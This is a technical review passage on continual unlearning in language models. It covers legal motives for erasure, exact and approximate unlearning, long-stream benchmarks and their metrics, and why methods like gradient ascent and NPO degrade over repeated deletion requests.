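# Continual unlearning in language models: can one method be versatile, efficient and robust?

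## What is continual unlearning, and what does the question demand?

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Most methods for language models are single-shot, meaning they remove one set of data in a single run. In continual unlearning, requests keep arriving over the life of the model, so each removal starts from the model that the previous one produced.

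Suppose a cooking forum has trained a language model on its members' posts to answer questions about recipes. Over the next five years, a few members close their accounts each week and ask the forum to erase their data. The forum can delete their posts from its database within minutes, but the model retains what it learned from them.

### How a language model stores what it learned

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text and gives a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (billions of them in current models) that set how strongly one part of the network affects another.

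Training adjusts the model's weights, which start out random. The training program feeds in some text and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved a little. The program multiplies the gradient by a small constant, the learning rate, and shifts each weight by the result to reduce the loss (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019, *Machine Unlearning*). Then it repeats the process with the next piece of text. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model, using a smaller, more specialised set of texts, and is what a forum would do in practice.

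This process never stores a post as a separate record. Each post changes a great many weights very slightly, and later posts change the same weights again. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, addressed this in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The board wrote that models usually contain no separate records that anyone could isolate, but that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters (another word for weights), and people may still be able to extract it.

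Bourtoule and colleagues give several reasons why the forum cannot work out how far a post moved the weights and then move them back. There was no efficient way to measure what one data point did to the weights of a deep network, and *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) still lists this as an open problem. The program also draws the data in a random order, so the same posts give different weights on different runs. The most awkward reason is that each gradient depends on the current weights, so a post read in the first hour affected every later update, including those made on other people's posts. Subtracting the original shift would leave those later effects in place.

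### Why people ask for removal

European data protection law gives the clearest reason. Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR, gives people a right to have an organisation erase personal data about them "without undue delay". *Right of deletion*, from Spain's tax agency (Agencia Tributaria), lists the grounds, which include that the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose and that the person has withdrawn consent. A member who closes a forum account could plausibly rely on either. *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists exceptions to the right, including freedom of expression, legal obligations and scientific research.

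How far this right applies to a trained model is less settled. France's data protection authority, CNIL, in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), holds that it does apply to models that are not anonymous, and regards retraining as the most effective response. Where retraining is disproportionate, CNIL accepts output filters, though these leave the model itself unchanged. It also accepts that cost can justify a refusal. For example, if a public figure asks for erasure from a large language model built on public sources, the provider may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. Some lawyers read the law more strictly. Juliussen and co-authors, quoted by Grasshoff and colleagues, argue that full retraining is the only method with a proven guarantee, and that people therefore have a legal basis to demand it. A cheap and dependable unlearning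 method would remove much of the justification for refusal, and CNIL warns providers that they may later have to grant requests they can now decline.

Copyright is a second source of requests. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, cite the newspapers that have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the alleged use of their articles. Developers also want to remove knowledge that helps people do harm, as Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, which reviews more than 180 papers.

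Harmful content fits the idea of unlearning less well than the other two. A departing member's posts are a definite set of texts, but before a model can be made to forget how to make a bomb, somebody has to decide whether to remove only the step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would therefore keep the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of precisely specified data, and would call the rest suppression, editing or alignment. They are concerned that a model that refuses to discuss a subject will pass any test that checks only whether it stays silent, even though its weights still contain the knowledge.

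### Exact and approximate unlearning

The forget set is the data named in a request, and the retain set is data that represents what the model should still know. The retain model is a model trained without the forget set, and is the standard of comparison.

Let D be the training data, F the forget set and A the training procedure. Training is partly random, so A(D) can be any of a range of models, each with some probability. An unlearning procedure U is exact if U(A(D), F) has the same probability distribution as A(D without F) for every D and F. The unlearned model must be one that training without F could equally well have produced, but its weights need not match those of any particular retrained model.

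Approximate unlearning relaxes this. One picks a measure of distance between the two distributions, over weights or over behaviour, and asks that the distance stay below a tolerance τ. A common version comes from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much any one record can affect a result. For every set S of possible models it requires

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

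and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. Small ε and δ mean that an observer could hardly tell which procedure produced the model.

Work on language models seldom proves anything of this kind. Yoon and colleagues find that unlearning is usually judged successful when the model fails to correctly answer questions about the forget set, and they object that a lower score is not always better. Suppose one member wrote the forum's best posts on sourdough. If the model had never read them, it would still know something about sourdough from everyone else. After correct unlearning, it should know that much and no more. A model that can no longer say anything about bread has forgotten too much, even though it would get a perfect score on a test that only counts failures to answer correctly. The opposite error, forgetting too little, is easy to miss. If the model learned a general skill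 from the removed posts, such as scaling a recipe, and is still better at it than the retain model, then some of the posts' influence remains.

The best-known exact method is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced in the same 2019 paper. The forum would divide its posts into, say, 20 shards and train a separate model on each, with no exchange of gradients. Within each shard, it would add the posts in slices and save the weights before each new slice. To answer a question, the forum runs all 20 models and takes a majority vote. When a member leaves, the forum finds the shard and slice that hold her posts, returns to the weights it saved just before that slice, and retrains from there without her posts. The other 19 models were not trained on her posts, so they don't need to change.

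For a single request, S shards and R slices give a best-case speed-up of (R+1)S/2 over full retraining, or 510 with 20 shards and 50 slices. Bourtoule and colleagues measured far smaller speed-ups of 4.63 for eight requests on a dataset of purchases, 2.45 for 18 requests on images of house numbers, and 1.36 for 39 requests on ImageNet, a large and varied image collection. Much of the difference arises because more requests affect more shards. Eight requests that fall at random on 20 shards affect between six and seven of them on average, and 39 requests affect about 17. Splitting the data also lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 19.45 percentage points, since each model had seen so little data, although starting from a pretrained model reduced that loss to about two points.

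All of these problems are worse for large language models. Using more shards means less retraining per deletion but more models to train and store. *SoK* (2026), a review of ways to make models forget, concludes that later refinements have not removed this trade-off. With 20 shards and 50 slices, the forum would hold about 1,000 saved sets of weights. At two bytes per weight, that is about 16 terabytes for a model with eight billion weights and two petabytes for one with a trillion. Retraining is a bigger problem than storage. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), another survey, describes even partial retraining as infeasible at that scale, and Qiu and colleagues add that SISA cannot help with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

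Qiu and colleagues also describe a variant that needs less computation. It leaves the pretrained model unchanged and applies the sharding only to small trainable additions called adapters. This is an option for a forum whose posts entered the model only through fine-tuning, but it does nothing about posts from the open web that were already in the pretraining data.

### A stream of requests

Let M₀ be the model that the forum first trained. Requests arrive as forget sets D₁, D₂, …, Dₜ, and each update works on the result of the one before:

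Mᵢ = U(Mᵢ₋₁, Dᵢ), for i = 1, …, t.

After round t, the model should have lost the influence of D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ Dₜ and nothing else. The ideal comparison is a model trained on all the data outside that union, so the comparison model changes with every round.

Grouping requests reduces the number of updates, but a model would still need them repeatedly. CNIL allows periodic retraining that deals with several requests together, but the GDPR gives an organisation one month to respond, and at most two more when requests are complex or numerous. Over five years, a forum that always took the full three months would run 20 updates, and one that worked monthly would run 60.

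In this formula, any damage from round one is carried into round two. A one per cent loss of quality would be hard to detect in a single-shot test, but if each round removed one per cent of the model's remaining quality, only about 55 per cent would be left after 60 rounds. Real methods can do much more damage. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) applied gradient ascent, which runs training backwards to raise the loss on the forget set. They used Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights. One removal did little harm, but over a sequence of removals accuracy fell steeply within 25 requests, on the retained data as well as the forget set.

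Requests also overlap. Forum members quote each other, so a post by someone who left in the first year may remain quoted in a post by someone who leaves in the third. The model then has to forget much the same text twice, and between the two requests the text belongs partly to the retain set. An update for one member can disturb an earlier member's deletion or damage knowledge that nobody asked to remove. Both effects are called interference.

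The forum could avoid the chain by going back to M₀ each time and removing the whole accumulated forget set in one run. It would then have to keep M₀ and every post it had promised to erase, and the job would grow with each departure.

### The question and its four demands

The question comes from the paper that introduced the FIT procedure. In January 2026 Xu and colleagues asked whether one framework could keep the versatility of single-shot methods, match the efficiency of methods designed for streams of requests, and withstand both model collapse and the recovery of removed content. In their May 2026 revision, they list four demands on a framework that builds on standard single-shot methods. It should keep the simplicity of single-shot objectives, match the efficiency and effectiveness of specialised stream methods such as ALKN, resist catastrophic forgetting over long sequences, and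 be robust to recovery after unlearning.

"Versatility" has thus become "simplicity of single-shot objectives", which is a different property. An objective is the loss function that defines what counts as forgetting. Many single-shot methods add two terms, one that removes the forget set and one, with an adjustable weight, that protects the retain set. A method with a very simple objective might work only on short question-and-answer pairs, while a method that accepts any objective might need complicated additional components. Versatility is the more demanding standard, and also the fairer one, because Xu and colleagues still present results for personal, copyrighted and harmful text on five models. It can be tested by changing the objective, the kind of data or the model, one at a time, and checking whether the method still works without new components. Yoon and colleagues' terms allow harmful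 content to be included as long as it comes as a definite set of texts.

Efficiency covers four things: the computation each request takes and whether it rises as requests accumulate, the processor memory an update occupies, the storage that builds up over the years, and any delay when someone uses the model. A method can do well on one and badly on another. SISA, for example, saves computation at deletion but needs more storage and 20 answers to every question. Xu and colleagues report efficiency only as processor memory. Their baseline, ALKN, is also a lenient one, since they themselves describe its inspection of gradients as resource-intensive.

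The third demand involves two kinds of forgetting. The forum wants the model to lose the departing members' influence without catastrophic forgetting, which is a severe loss of utility. Utility here means the model's performance on everything that nobody asked it to forget. (Grasshoff and colleagues call this loss "catastrophic unlearning".) Checking for it requires comparing the model with the retain model for that stage after every round, or at least at regular stages. It also requires general tests unrelated to the forum, such as arithmetic problems, and rechecking the earliest deletions to see whether they still hold. The length of the sequence matters a good deal. Xu and colleagues tested up to 300 requests, while earlier work had typically tested fewer than ten. They also consider a hostile case, in which people send a flood of requests to wreck the model.

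The last demand concerns recovery, the return of removed knowledge, which can happen without an attacker. If the forum later fine-tunes its model on new posts, that alone can bring back old ones, an effect known as relearning. Quantization, which stores each weight at lower precision so that the model can run on phones, can also restore what an update had hidden. The test is to fine-tune or quantize the unlearned model and then ask it again about the departed members. Xu and colleagues exclude an attacker who holds the forget set, arguing that this is unrealistic and defeats the purpose of privacy. That is reasonable for private messages but less so for public posts, which other sites may have copied.

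All four demands concern the model's weights. Xu and colleagues list completeness as a separate kind of evidence in their survey because a deployed system may also hold the same information in search indexes, caches and stored conversations, which changes to the weights don't affect.

The third and fourth demands also conflict. Every update moves the weights further from where they started, and the accumulated distance is called parameter drift. According to Xu and colleagues, too much drift makes the model collapse, and too little leaves the removed knowledge recoverable.

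## How is success measured over a stream of deletion requests?

The retain model, which is trained without the data to be forgotten, sets the target score for every test, and that score is often well above zero. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trained one model on a collection of BBC news articles and another on the same collection minus the articles to be forgotten. It then asked both models about those articles and scored their answers from 0 to 100 by overlap with the correct ones. The first model scored 63.9. The second, which had never seen the articles, still scored 33.1, presumably because the wording of the questions and the other news stories contain many clues to the answers. An unlearned model should therefore score about 33 rather than zero.

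Outsiders can't build the true retain model for a large language model, if only because they don't have the original training data. Researchers use a substitute, which Xu and colleagues adopted from TOFU, an earlier benchmark. They take a finished model and texts it cannot have seen, usually because another model has just generated them. They fine-tune one copy of the finished model on all the texts, to stand in for the original model, and a second copy on only the texts to be kept, to serve as the retain model. They then apply the unlearning method to the first copy and compare the result with the second.

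The substitute only works if the texts are new to the model. Xu and colleagues checked that their base models did badly on the invented texts before fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues used real text, so they chose a model released before the news articles appeared. For a second test on the Harry Potter books, they chose a model whose pretraining data did not include the books.

### The benchmarks

TOFU consists of 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each. MUSE is much larger, with about 800,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of news in its standard forget set. It also adds criteria that TOFU lacks, such as whether the model repeats passages word for word. RWKU covers personal information that models learned in pretraining. Researchers mainly use all three for single-shot tests, although Lee and colleagues also split a larger news set into four parts and removed them one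 at a time.

Xu and colleagues built PCH for streams of deletion requests. Its 600 items, all written by GPT-4o, are divided equally into personal, copyrighted and harmful content. The personal items are profiles of invented people, and a typical question is which street Liam Hawthorne lives on. The copyrighted items are made-up research papers and pieces of code. The harmful items are rumours, conspiracy theories and hateful or biased statements, so PCH can't be used to test whether a method would remove knowledge of how to make a bomb. Each request deletes one item, and the tests run after every 60 requests, up to 300.

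PCH has 300 deletion requests, compared with four in MUSE, but each is much smaller. PCH items most commonly have fewer than 100 tokens. Even at 500 tokens each, all 300 deletions would total 150,000 tokens, less than a fifth of a single MUSE request. PCH therefore tests whether a method survives many small updates, rather than a few large ones as in MUSE. A forum would face small requests every week and a large one when a prolific member left.

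Two further benchmarks use multimodal models, which take images as well as text. *ICU-Bench* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) has 16,000 questions about images of 1,000 invented medical reports and labour contracts. Its stream has 100 tasks, each removing seven people. In some questions, the private details are masked in the image, so the model can answer only from memory. *MLUBench* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2026) covers 127 real entities, including films, buildings, animals and well-known people. It includes only questions that two models could already answer, because unlearning can be tested only on knowledge a model already has.

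| Benchmark | Where the model learned the material | Retain model | Requests in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Fine-tuning | Yes | 1 by design |
| MUSE | Fine-tuning | Yes | 4 (news only) |
| RWKU | Pretraining | No | 1 by design |
| PCH | Fine-tuning | Yes, partly estimated | Up to 300 |
| ICU-Bench | Fine-tuning | Not in the main results | 100 |
| MLUBench | Pretraining | No | 4, or 5 in an extra test |

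### Forget Degree and Retain Utility

PCH combines three measures. One is probability, the likelihood that the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for length. For a question q and an answer a with |a| tokens, it is P(a | q)^(1/|a|). If the model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the result is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

ROUGE-L compares the answer the model writes with the correct one. It finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. The score is the harmonic mean of the shares of the two texts that this sequence makes up. If Liam Hawthorne lives at "7928 Everglow St." and the model answers "7928 Everglow Avenue", two of the three words in each text match, so the score is 0.67.

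Token accuracy measures how often the model's top guess for the next token is right at each position in a text, given the correct text up to that point.

Xu and colleagues take the geometric mean of the three, once on the forget set and once on the retain set:

F = (Probability × ROUGE-L × Accuracy)^(1/3) on the forget set,

R = (Probability × ROUGE-L × Accuracy)^(1/3) on the retain set.

A geometric mean drops sharply when any one component is low, so a method can't make up for a terrible result on one measure with good results on the others. They compute the same two numbers for the retain model, call them FQ and RQ, and define

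Forget Degree = max(0, 1 − |F/FQ − 1|),

Retain Utility = max(0, 1 − |R/RQ − 1|).

Both measures run from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the unlearned model matches the retain model. Suppose the retain model scores 0.40 on the forget set. An unlearned model that scores 0.52 (30 per cent too high) or 0.28 (30 per cent too low) has a Forget Degree of 0.70. An unlearned model that scores 0 on the forget set has a Forget Degree of 0.

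Of the two models that score 0.70, the first has forgotten too little and the second too much. The forum would need to unlearn more in the first case and less in the second, but Forget Degree doesn't distinguish between them. Xu and colleagues describe the lower Forget Degree of some rival methods as a sign of incomplete forgetting, although forgetting too much could equally produce the same score. Publishing the ratio F/FQ beside the score would show which had happened.

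Averaging can hide even more, because each measure is averaged over everything deleted so far before it is compared with the retain model. Suppose the retain model scores 0.40 on every item on all three measures, while the unlearned model scores 0.28 on the older half of the deletions and 0.52 on the newer half. The unlearned model's averages are also 0.40, so Forget Degree is a perfect 1.00, although its score on every item is off by 30 per cent. This could easily happen in a stream, where later updates keep lowering the scores on older items while the newest items have had only one update.

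A method's Forget Degree should also be compared with that of the original model. In this example, the original model would get a Forget Degree of 0 if it scores 0.80 or more, but 0.50 if it scores 0.60. The main results for PCH omit the model before unlearning, so it is hard to tell how much of a middling Forget Degree is due to the method.

MUSE includes a measure whose sign shows the direction of the error. Lee and colleagues run a membership test, which uses the probabilities a model gives to a text to infer whether the text was in its training data. They measure how well the test separates the forgotten articles from articles the model never saw, and compare this with the result for the retain model. A large negative score means that too much of the articles' influence remains, and a large positive score means that the model gives them abnormally low probabilities. On the news data,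 gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set scored +108. Replacing that ordinary training with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set gave a score of −96, close to the −99.8 of a model that had unlearned nothing. Absolute values would have made these two failures look much the same.

Forgetting too much is also a privacy problem. If a model assigns a member's posts much lower probability than posts it was never trained on, an outsider can infer that the member's posts were once in the training data and that someone had them removed.

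### Low forget scores from broken models

Many studies report plain accuracy on the forget set and treat lower as better. ICU-Bench shows how badly this can mislead. Wang and colleagues tested MANU on Qwen2-VL-7B, a multimodal model with seven billion weights. MANU prunes the parts of a network most involved in the unwanted knowledge. Before any unlearning, the model correctly answered 89.1 per cent of the image questions about the people in the final task. After 100 tasks with MANU, it correctly answered 21.8 per cent.

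MANU did well on that figure alone, but it made the model forget the patients and employees largely by damaging the model as a whole. Accuracy on the people the model was supposed to remember fell from 88.1 to 25.2 per cent. On VQAv2, a general test of questions about pictures, it fell from 76.8 to 10.3 per cent. The model's answers also scored only about 0.45 out of 2 for fluency, where 0 means unreadable.

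Measures of stability can make this kind of collapse look like an improvement. Wang and colleagues report the average change in retain accuracy from one batch of ten tasks to the next, where smaller is better. MANU's figure improved from 11.42 points after 50 tasks to 5.12 after 100. Multiplying these averages by the number of steps between batches (four and nine) gives a total change of 45.7 points over the first half of the stream and 46.1 over the whole of it. Accuracy hardly changed in the second half because it had already collapsed. MANU also did well on forgetting rebound, the average rise in accuracy on earlier deletions between batches, with only 0.34 points after 100 tasks, but a model that can hardly answer anything has little chance to show that it remembers.

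The rebound measure is more useful on a model that still works. With MMUnlearner, another multimodal method, answers stayed fluent, at about 1.8 out of 2, but rebound averaged 5.45 points after 100 tasks, the highest of the methods with a result. Testing only the newest request would have missed this rebound. ICU-Bench scores current and earlier deletions separately, while PCH pools them.

Forget Degree does detect a complete collapse, since a model that scores zero on the forget set gets a Forget Degree of zero. It is less reliable when the collapse is partial. Suppose a method only damages the whole model a little more with every request, so that its forget score falls from 0.80 towards zero. When the score passes 0.40, its Forget Degree is perfect. Only Retain Utility and general tests would show the damage, so Forget Degree means very little without them.

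The entities in MLUBench come from pretraining, so building a retain model for comparison would mean pretraining again from scratch. Li and colleagues instead use GPT-4o to grade each answer about a forgotten entity from 0 to 2, with 2 for a clear refusal. A wrong answer scores 0, even though a model that had never heard of a film might well guess at its director. This grading rewards the behaviour that Yoon and colleagues warned about, in which a model stays silent about things it still knows.

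Counting refusals as success also favours methods that train models to refuse. Li and colleagues' method, LUMoE, trains adapters to refuse and scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on LLaVA-7B, an open multimodal model. Gradient ascent, which has no such training, scored 0.38 after its first task. Some of that gap must come from the choice of measure. The baselines' loss of utility is better evidence against them because it doesn't depend on refusals.

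### Weak points of PCH

PCH is the only text benchmark here with a long stream, and most of the evidence for FIT rests on it, so its faults matter more than the others'. One fault is that some of its baselines are estimated. Each stage of a stream needs its own retain model, but Xu and colleagues considered it impractical to store one for every step, so they estimated the intermediate baselines by interpolating linearly between the fine-tuned model and the first retain model they had trained. They concede that this may shift the scores slightly, but argue that comparisons between methods stay fair because every method is compared with the same baseline.

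That argument fails when two methods lie on opposite sides of the target. Suppose the true retain score is 0.40, method A scores 0.38 and method B scores 0.44. Forget Degree is then 0.95 for A and 0.90 for B, so A ranks higher. If the straight-line baseline is 0.44 instead, A gets 0.86 and B gets 1.00, so the same baseline error reverses their order. It would not reverse the order of methods separated by large gaps, but it may when they differ by a few hundredths. Xu and colleagues report results at only five points in the stream, and the whole dataset has 600 mostly short items, so training five real retain models looks feasible.

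The other problem is that every item enters the model through fine-tuning. *PULSE* (2025) raises the same objection to TOFU and MUSE, and *PreUnlearn* (2026) treats removing fine-tuned facts and removing pretrained knowledge as two kinds of unlearning. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, DUAL, to compare the two. It contains about 28,600 facts from the public database Wikidata, each labelled by popularity. The paper finds that facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning respond differently to unlearning.

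Other experiments suggest that knowledge added by fine-tuning is easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) tested five unlearning methods on Llama 2, comparing invented people added by fine-tuning with celebrities covered in pretraining. Across the five methods, the fine-tuned knowledge was easier to remove. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, found the same in two multimodal models. They fine-tuned the models on real faces and landmarks paired with invented identities, then applied negative preference optimisation (NPO), which lowers the probability of unwanted answers more gently than gradient ascent. Accuracy on the fine-tuned items dropped sharply within the first pass through the data, while knowledge from pretraining faded much more slowly.

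Chew and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. Someone who wants to remove fine-tuned knowledge can, in principle, go back to the weights from before fine-tuning, at no cost to anything the model knew by then. Knowledge from pretraining has no such earlier point. They prove, under certain assumptions, that removing it always costs some other knowledge, and that the minimum cost is

μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K,

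where γ is the amount of forgetting required and μ, K and ε₀ are constants. Once γ is large, the first term dominates, so doubling the forgetting roughly quadruples the minimum cost. The free way out is less generous than it sounds for a stream, though. If the forum went back to the weights from before fine-tuning, it would lose every member's posts, including those it wanted to keep.

How much this weakens PCH depends on where the data came from. The forum fine-tuned its model on its own posts, and PCH imitates that situation fairly well. PCH scores are probably too optimistic for a developer who has to remove web pages from a large model's pretraining data.

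Xu and colleagues built both PCH and FIT, the method that does well on it. People who design a test and a method together tend to have the same difficulties in mind for both. For example, PCH includes people who share a name but differ in other details, and FIT has a filter designed to handle such cases. The other long streams have the same problem. The same team built LUMoE and MLUBench, and *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on ICU-Bench, with which it shares three authors. Xu and colleagues also ran FIT on TOFU and MUSE, which partly addresses this, but they scored it there with their own two measures.

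The ranking of methods can also depend on their settings. When Chew and colleagues compared two unlearning methods, one won clearly at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and the other won by a wide margin at 5 × 10⁻⁵, so they tune each method separately before ranking them. Xu and colleagues report a single learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶, for their unlearning runs. Shared settings are common in work on text, where Chew and colleagues think they do less harm than with images. But over 300 updates, even a slightly unsuitable learning rate can do damage many times.

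## Why do single-shot methods work once and fail when repeated?

Most single-shot methods fine-tune the model on the forget set with a loss that falls as the model forgets. They differ mainly in how they slow the updates once the model has forgotten enough. If a method doesn't slow them enough, an engineer can compensate in a single run by watching the scores and stopping early, but small errors in stopping add up over 60 or 300 runs.

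### Gradient ascent has no floor

Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to a text x. Ordinary training minimises −log p(x), which makes the text more likely. Gradient ascent minimises the opposite:

L_GA = average of log p(x) over the forget set.

A text with probability 0.01 contributes about −4.6 to this loss, and each further tenfold drop in its probability subtracts another 2.3. The probability can keep shrinking indefinitely, so the loss has no lower bound and the procedure has no natural stopping point.

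The problem gets worse because gradient ascent pushes harder on a text as the model forgets it. A language model scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, a small change in its score changes log p by (1 − p) times as much. In ordinary training, this factor shrinks as the model learns the text, so learning slows down by itself. In gradient ascent, the factor grows as p falls, from 0.1 when p is 0.9 to 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.99 when p is 0.01.

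*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced ALKN, proves a version of this for logistic regression, a simple model that chooses between two classes using a weighted sum of its inputs. Under gradient ascent, the size of the gradient never falls below a positive constant, and the loss goes to minus infinity.

Someone has to decide when to stop unlearning, and it is easy to stop too late. In the MUSE tests, Lee and colleagues checked the model after every pass through the forget set and stopped as soon as its score on the retain set fell below the retain model's. On the news data, the original model scored 55.2 and the retain model 55.0. Gradient ascent finished at 0, so the score must have dropped from at least 55 to 0 within a single pass.

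Gradient ascent is also incomplete as a way of undoing training. Lee, Rim and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models*, worked out what a full correction would require. If we leave out the learning rate and suppose that the model read one text at a time, then

retrained weights = current weights + g(x) + S.

Here g(x) is the gradient that x produced when the model trained on it, and S is the effect of x on every later update, which nobody can compute exactly. Gradient ascent accounts only for g(x), and computes it at the current weights instead of the weights at that time. Each unlearning request therefore leaves an error in the weights, and the errors accumulate.

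### Adding a retain term

The usual remedy is a second term that protects the retain set:

L = L_GA(forget set) + λ · L_retain(retain set),

where λ sets how much protection counts. In GA+GD, the retain term is the ordinary training loss, −log p(x), on retained texts. In GA+KL, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. At each position in a retained text it is

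Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / p_ref(v)),

summed over every token v in the vocabulary, where p_ref comes from a frozen reference model, normally the model before unlearning. GA+GD trains the model to get retained texts right. GA+KL trains it to predict what the reference model would have predicted, including its doubts and mistakes.

The combined loss has no lower bound. A model that guessed at random among 100,000 tokens would have a retain loss of about 11.5 per token. With λ at 1, gradient ascent could offset this loss entirely by making each forget-set token another 100,000 times less likely. This is an extreme case, but it shows why safety depends on choosing λ well and stopping in time.

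The choice of retain term can matter a great deal, even in a single run. Lee, Rim and colleagues removed 32 short passages from OPT-2.7B, an older open model. Its average accuracy on nine classification tests fell from 53.8 per cent to 37.0 with gradient ascent alone, and to 42.1 when they added ordinary training on retained text. When they instead trained the model to match the original's full predictions on retained text, much as GA+KL does, accuracy was 52.2. They derived this version by approximating S as if the forgotten passage had been the second-last thing the model was trained on.

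Some models don't need the protection. Gradient ascent alone lowered the score of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model of the same size, by only 0.3 points. Lee, Rim and colleagues suspect that this is because GPT-Neo's training data contained many duplicates, while OPT's developers had removed most of them. Plain gradient ascent therefore can't always be relied on to work even once.

### Random labels

Random labelling replaces the correct continuation of each forget-set text with a random one, ỹ, and trains on it in the ordinary way:

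L_RLabel = average of −log p(ỹ | x) over the forget set.

This loss does have a floor. If the labels are uniformly random tokens, the model minimizes the loss by giving every token the same probability. *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a milder form that pairs each passage with continuations from elsewhere in the forget set, so the labels are real language.

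The retain model was never trained on text about Liam Hawthorne, but after the words "Liam Hawthorne lives at" it would still predict a number or a street. A model at the floor of the random-label loss would give a comma or half a word in another language the same probability, so reaching that floor means unlearning some grammar along with the address. *FIT* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that over 300 requests, random labelling ruined Llama-3-8B as thoroughly as gradient ascent did.

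### Negative preference optimisation

NPO slows down according to how far the model has already moved. Let r = p(x)/p_ref(x), the probability of the text now divided by its probability under the reference model. The loss is

L_NPO = average of (2/β) · log(1 + r^β) over the forget set,

where β is a positive constant. It falls towards zero as r does, so it has a floor. Differentiating it gives the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

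w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β).

At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. As r falls, w falls too. With β at 0.1, the value MUSE uses, w is still 0.77 when r reaches 0.01, and 0.18 when r reaches 10⁻¹⁰.

These ratios are tiny because r covers a whole text. For an answer of 20 tokens, 0.01 means that each token has lost about a fifth of its probability, and 10⁻¹⁰ means that each has lost about two thirds. The weight therefore falls gradually over a sensible range. With a larger β, it falls much more sharply. At β = 1, the weight at r = 0.01 would be only 0.02.

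The choice of reference model matters a lot when requests arrive in a stream. The forum could keep its first model, M₀, as the reference, or it could use the model left by the previous request. Suppose earlier deletions have already reduced the probability of a member's posts to 10⁻¹⁰ of its value under M₀. If M₀ is still the reference when she leaves, her request starts with a weight of 0.18. If the forum has reset the reference, r returns to 1 and her request starts at full weight, which is more than five times as large, even though the model has already largely lost her posts.

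A sentence that several members quoted would fare worse, because if the reference is reset at each request, each one could cut the sentence's probability by another factor of 10¹⁰. If M₀ stayed the reference, the weight would fall to 0.02 after two such cuts, and later requests would barely lower the sentence's probability further.

Resetting the reference to the previous model harms the KL retain term in a similar way. The term then preserves whatever that model predicts, including any damage from earlier rounds. Avoiding this requires keeping M₀, which still contains the deleted members' posts.

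The mechanism that slows NPO's unlearning can also stop it from forgetting enough. When Dou and colleagues used NPO to remove copyrighted books from Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, the model kept its general abilities, but its continuations of those books matched the original text almost as closely as before. They point out that NPO depends on a reference model that may itself contain the copyrighted text.

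SimNPO, a later simplification, does without a reference model. It uses the average probability per token, q = p(x)^(1/|x|), where |x| is the number of tokens in the text:

L_SimNPO = average of −(2/β) · log σ(−β · log q − γ),

where σ is the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and γ is an optional margin. With γ at zero, the weight on the gradient of log q is 2q^β / (1 + q^β). If β is 2, the weight is 0.90 when q is 0.9 and 0.02 when q is 0.1.

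SimNPO suits a stream of unlearning requests better in one respect, because it automatically pushes less on half-forgotten text and has no reference model to reset. But it cannot distinguish a secret from common text. "Preheat the oven to 200 degrees" is likely under any model trained on a few recipes, including the retain model, and SimNPO would keep lowering its probability simply because it is likely.

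### Subtracting a task vector

Task-vector subtraction starts by doing the opposite of what one wants. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set until the copy knows the material even better, and then moves the original weights the other way:

θ_new = θ − λ(θ_ft − θ).

θ denotes the current weights, θ_ft the weights of the fine-tuned copy, and λ the step size. The difference θ_ft − θ is the task vector.

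The fine-tuning step uses the ordinary loss, which can't go below zero. Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove that in logistic regression this loss converges if the learning rate is small enough, and they take this as a reason to expect less damage than from gradient ascent. The proof doesn't cover the subtraction step, which relies on the assumption that if a step in one direction adds knowledge of the forget set, an equal step in the opposite direction removes it and does little else.

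Subtraction sometimes has almost no effect. In MUSE, a model scored 63.9 on questions about the news articles before subtraction and 66.2 after it. When Dou and colleagues removed whole books one after another, the same method erased them well at first but had wrecked Mistral-7B by the fifth book.

### What makes these methods versatile

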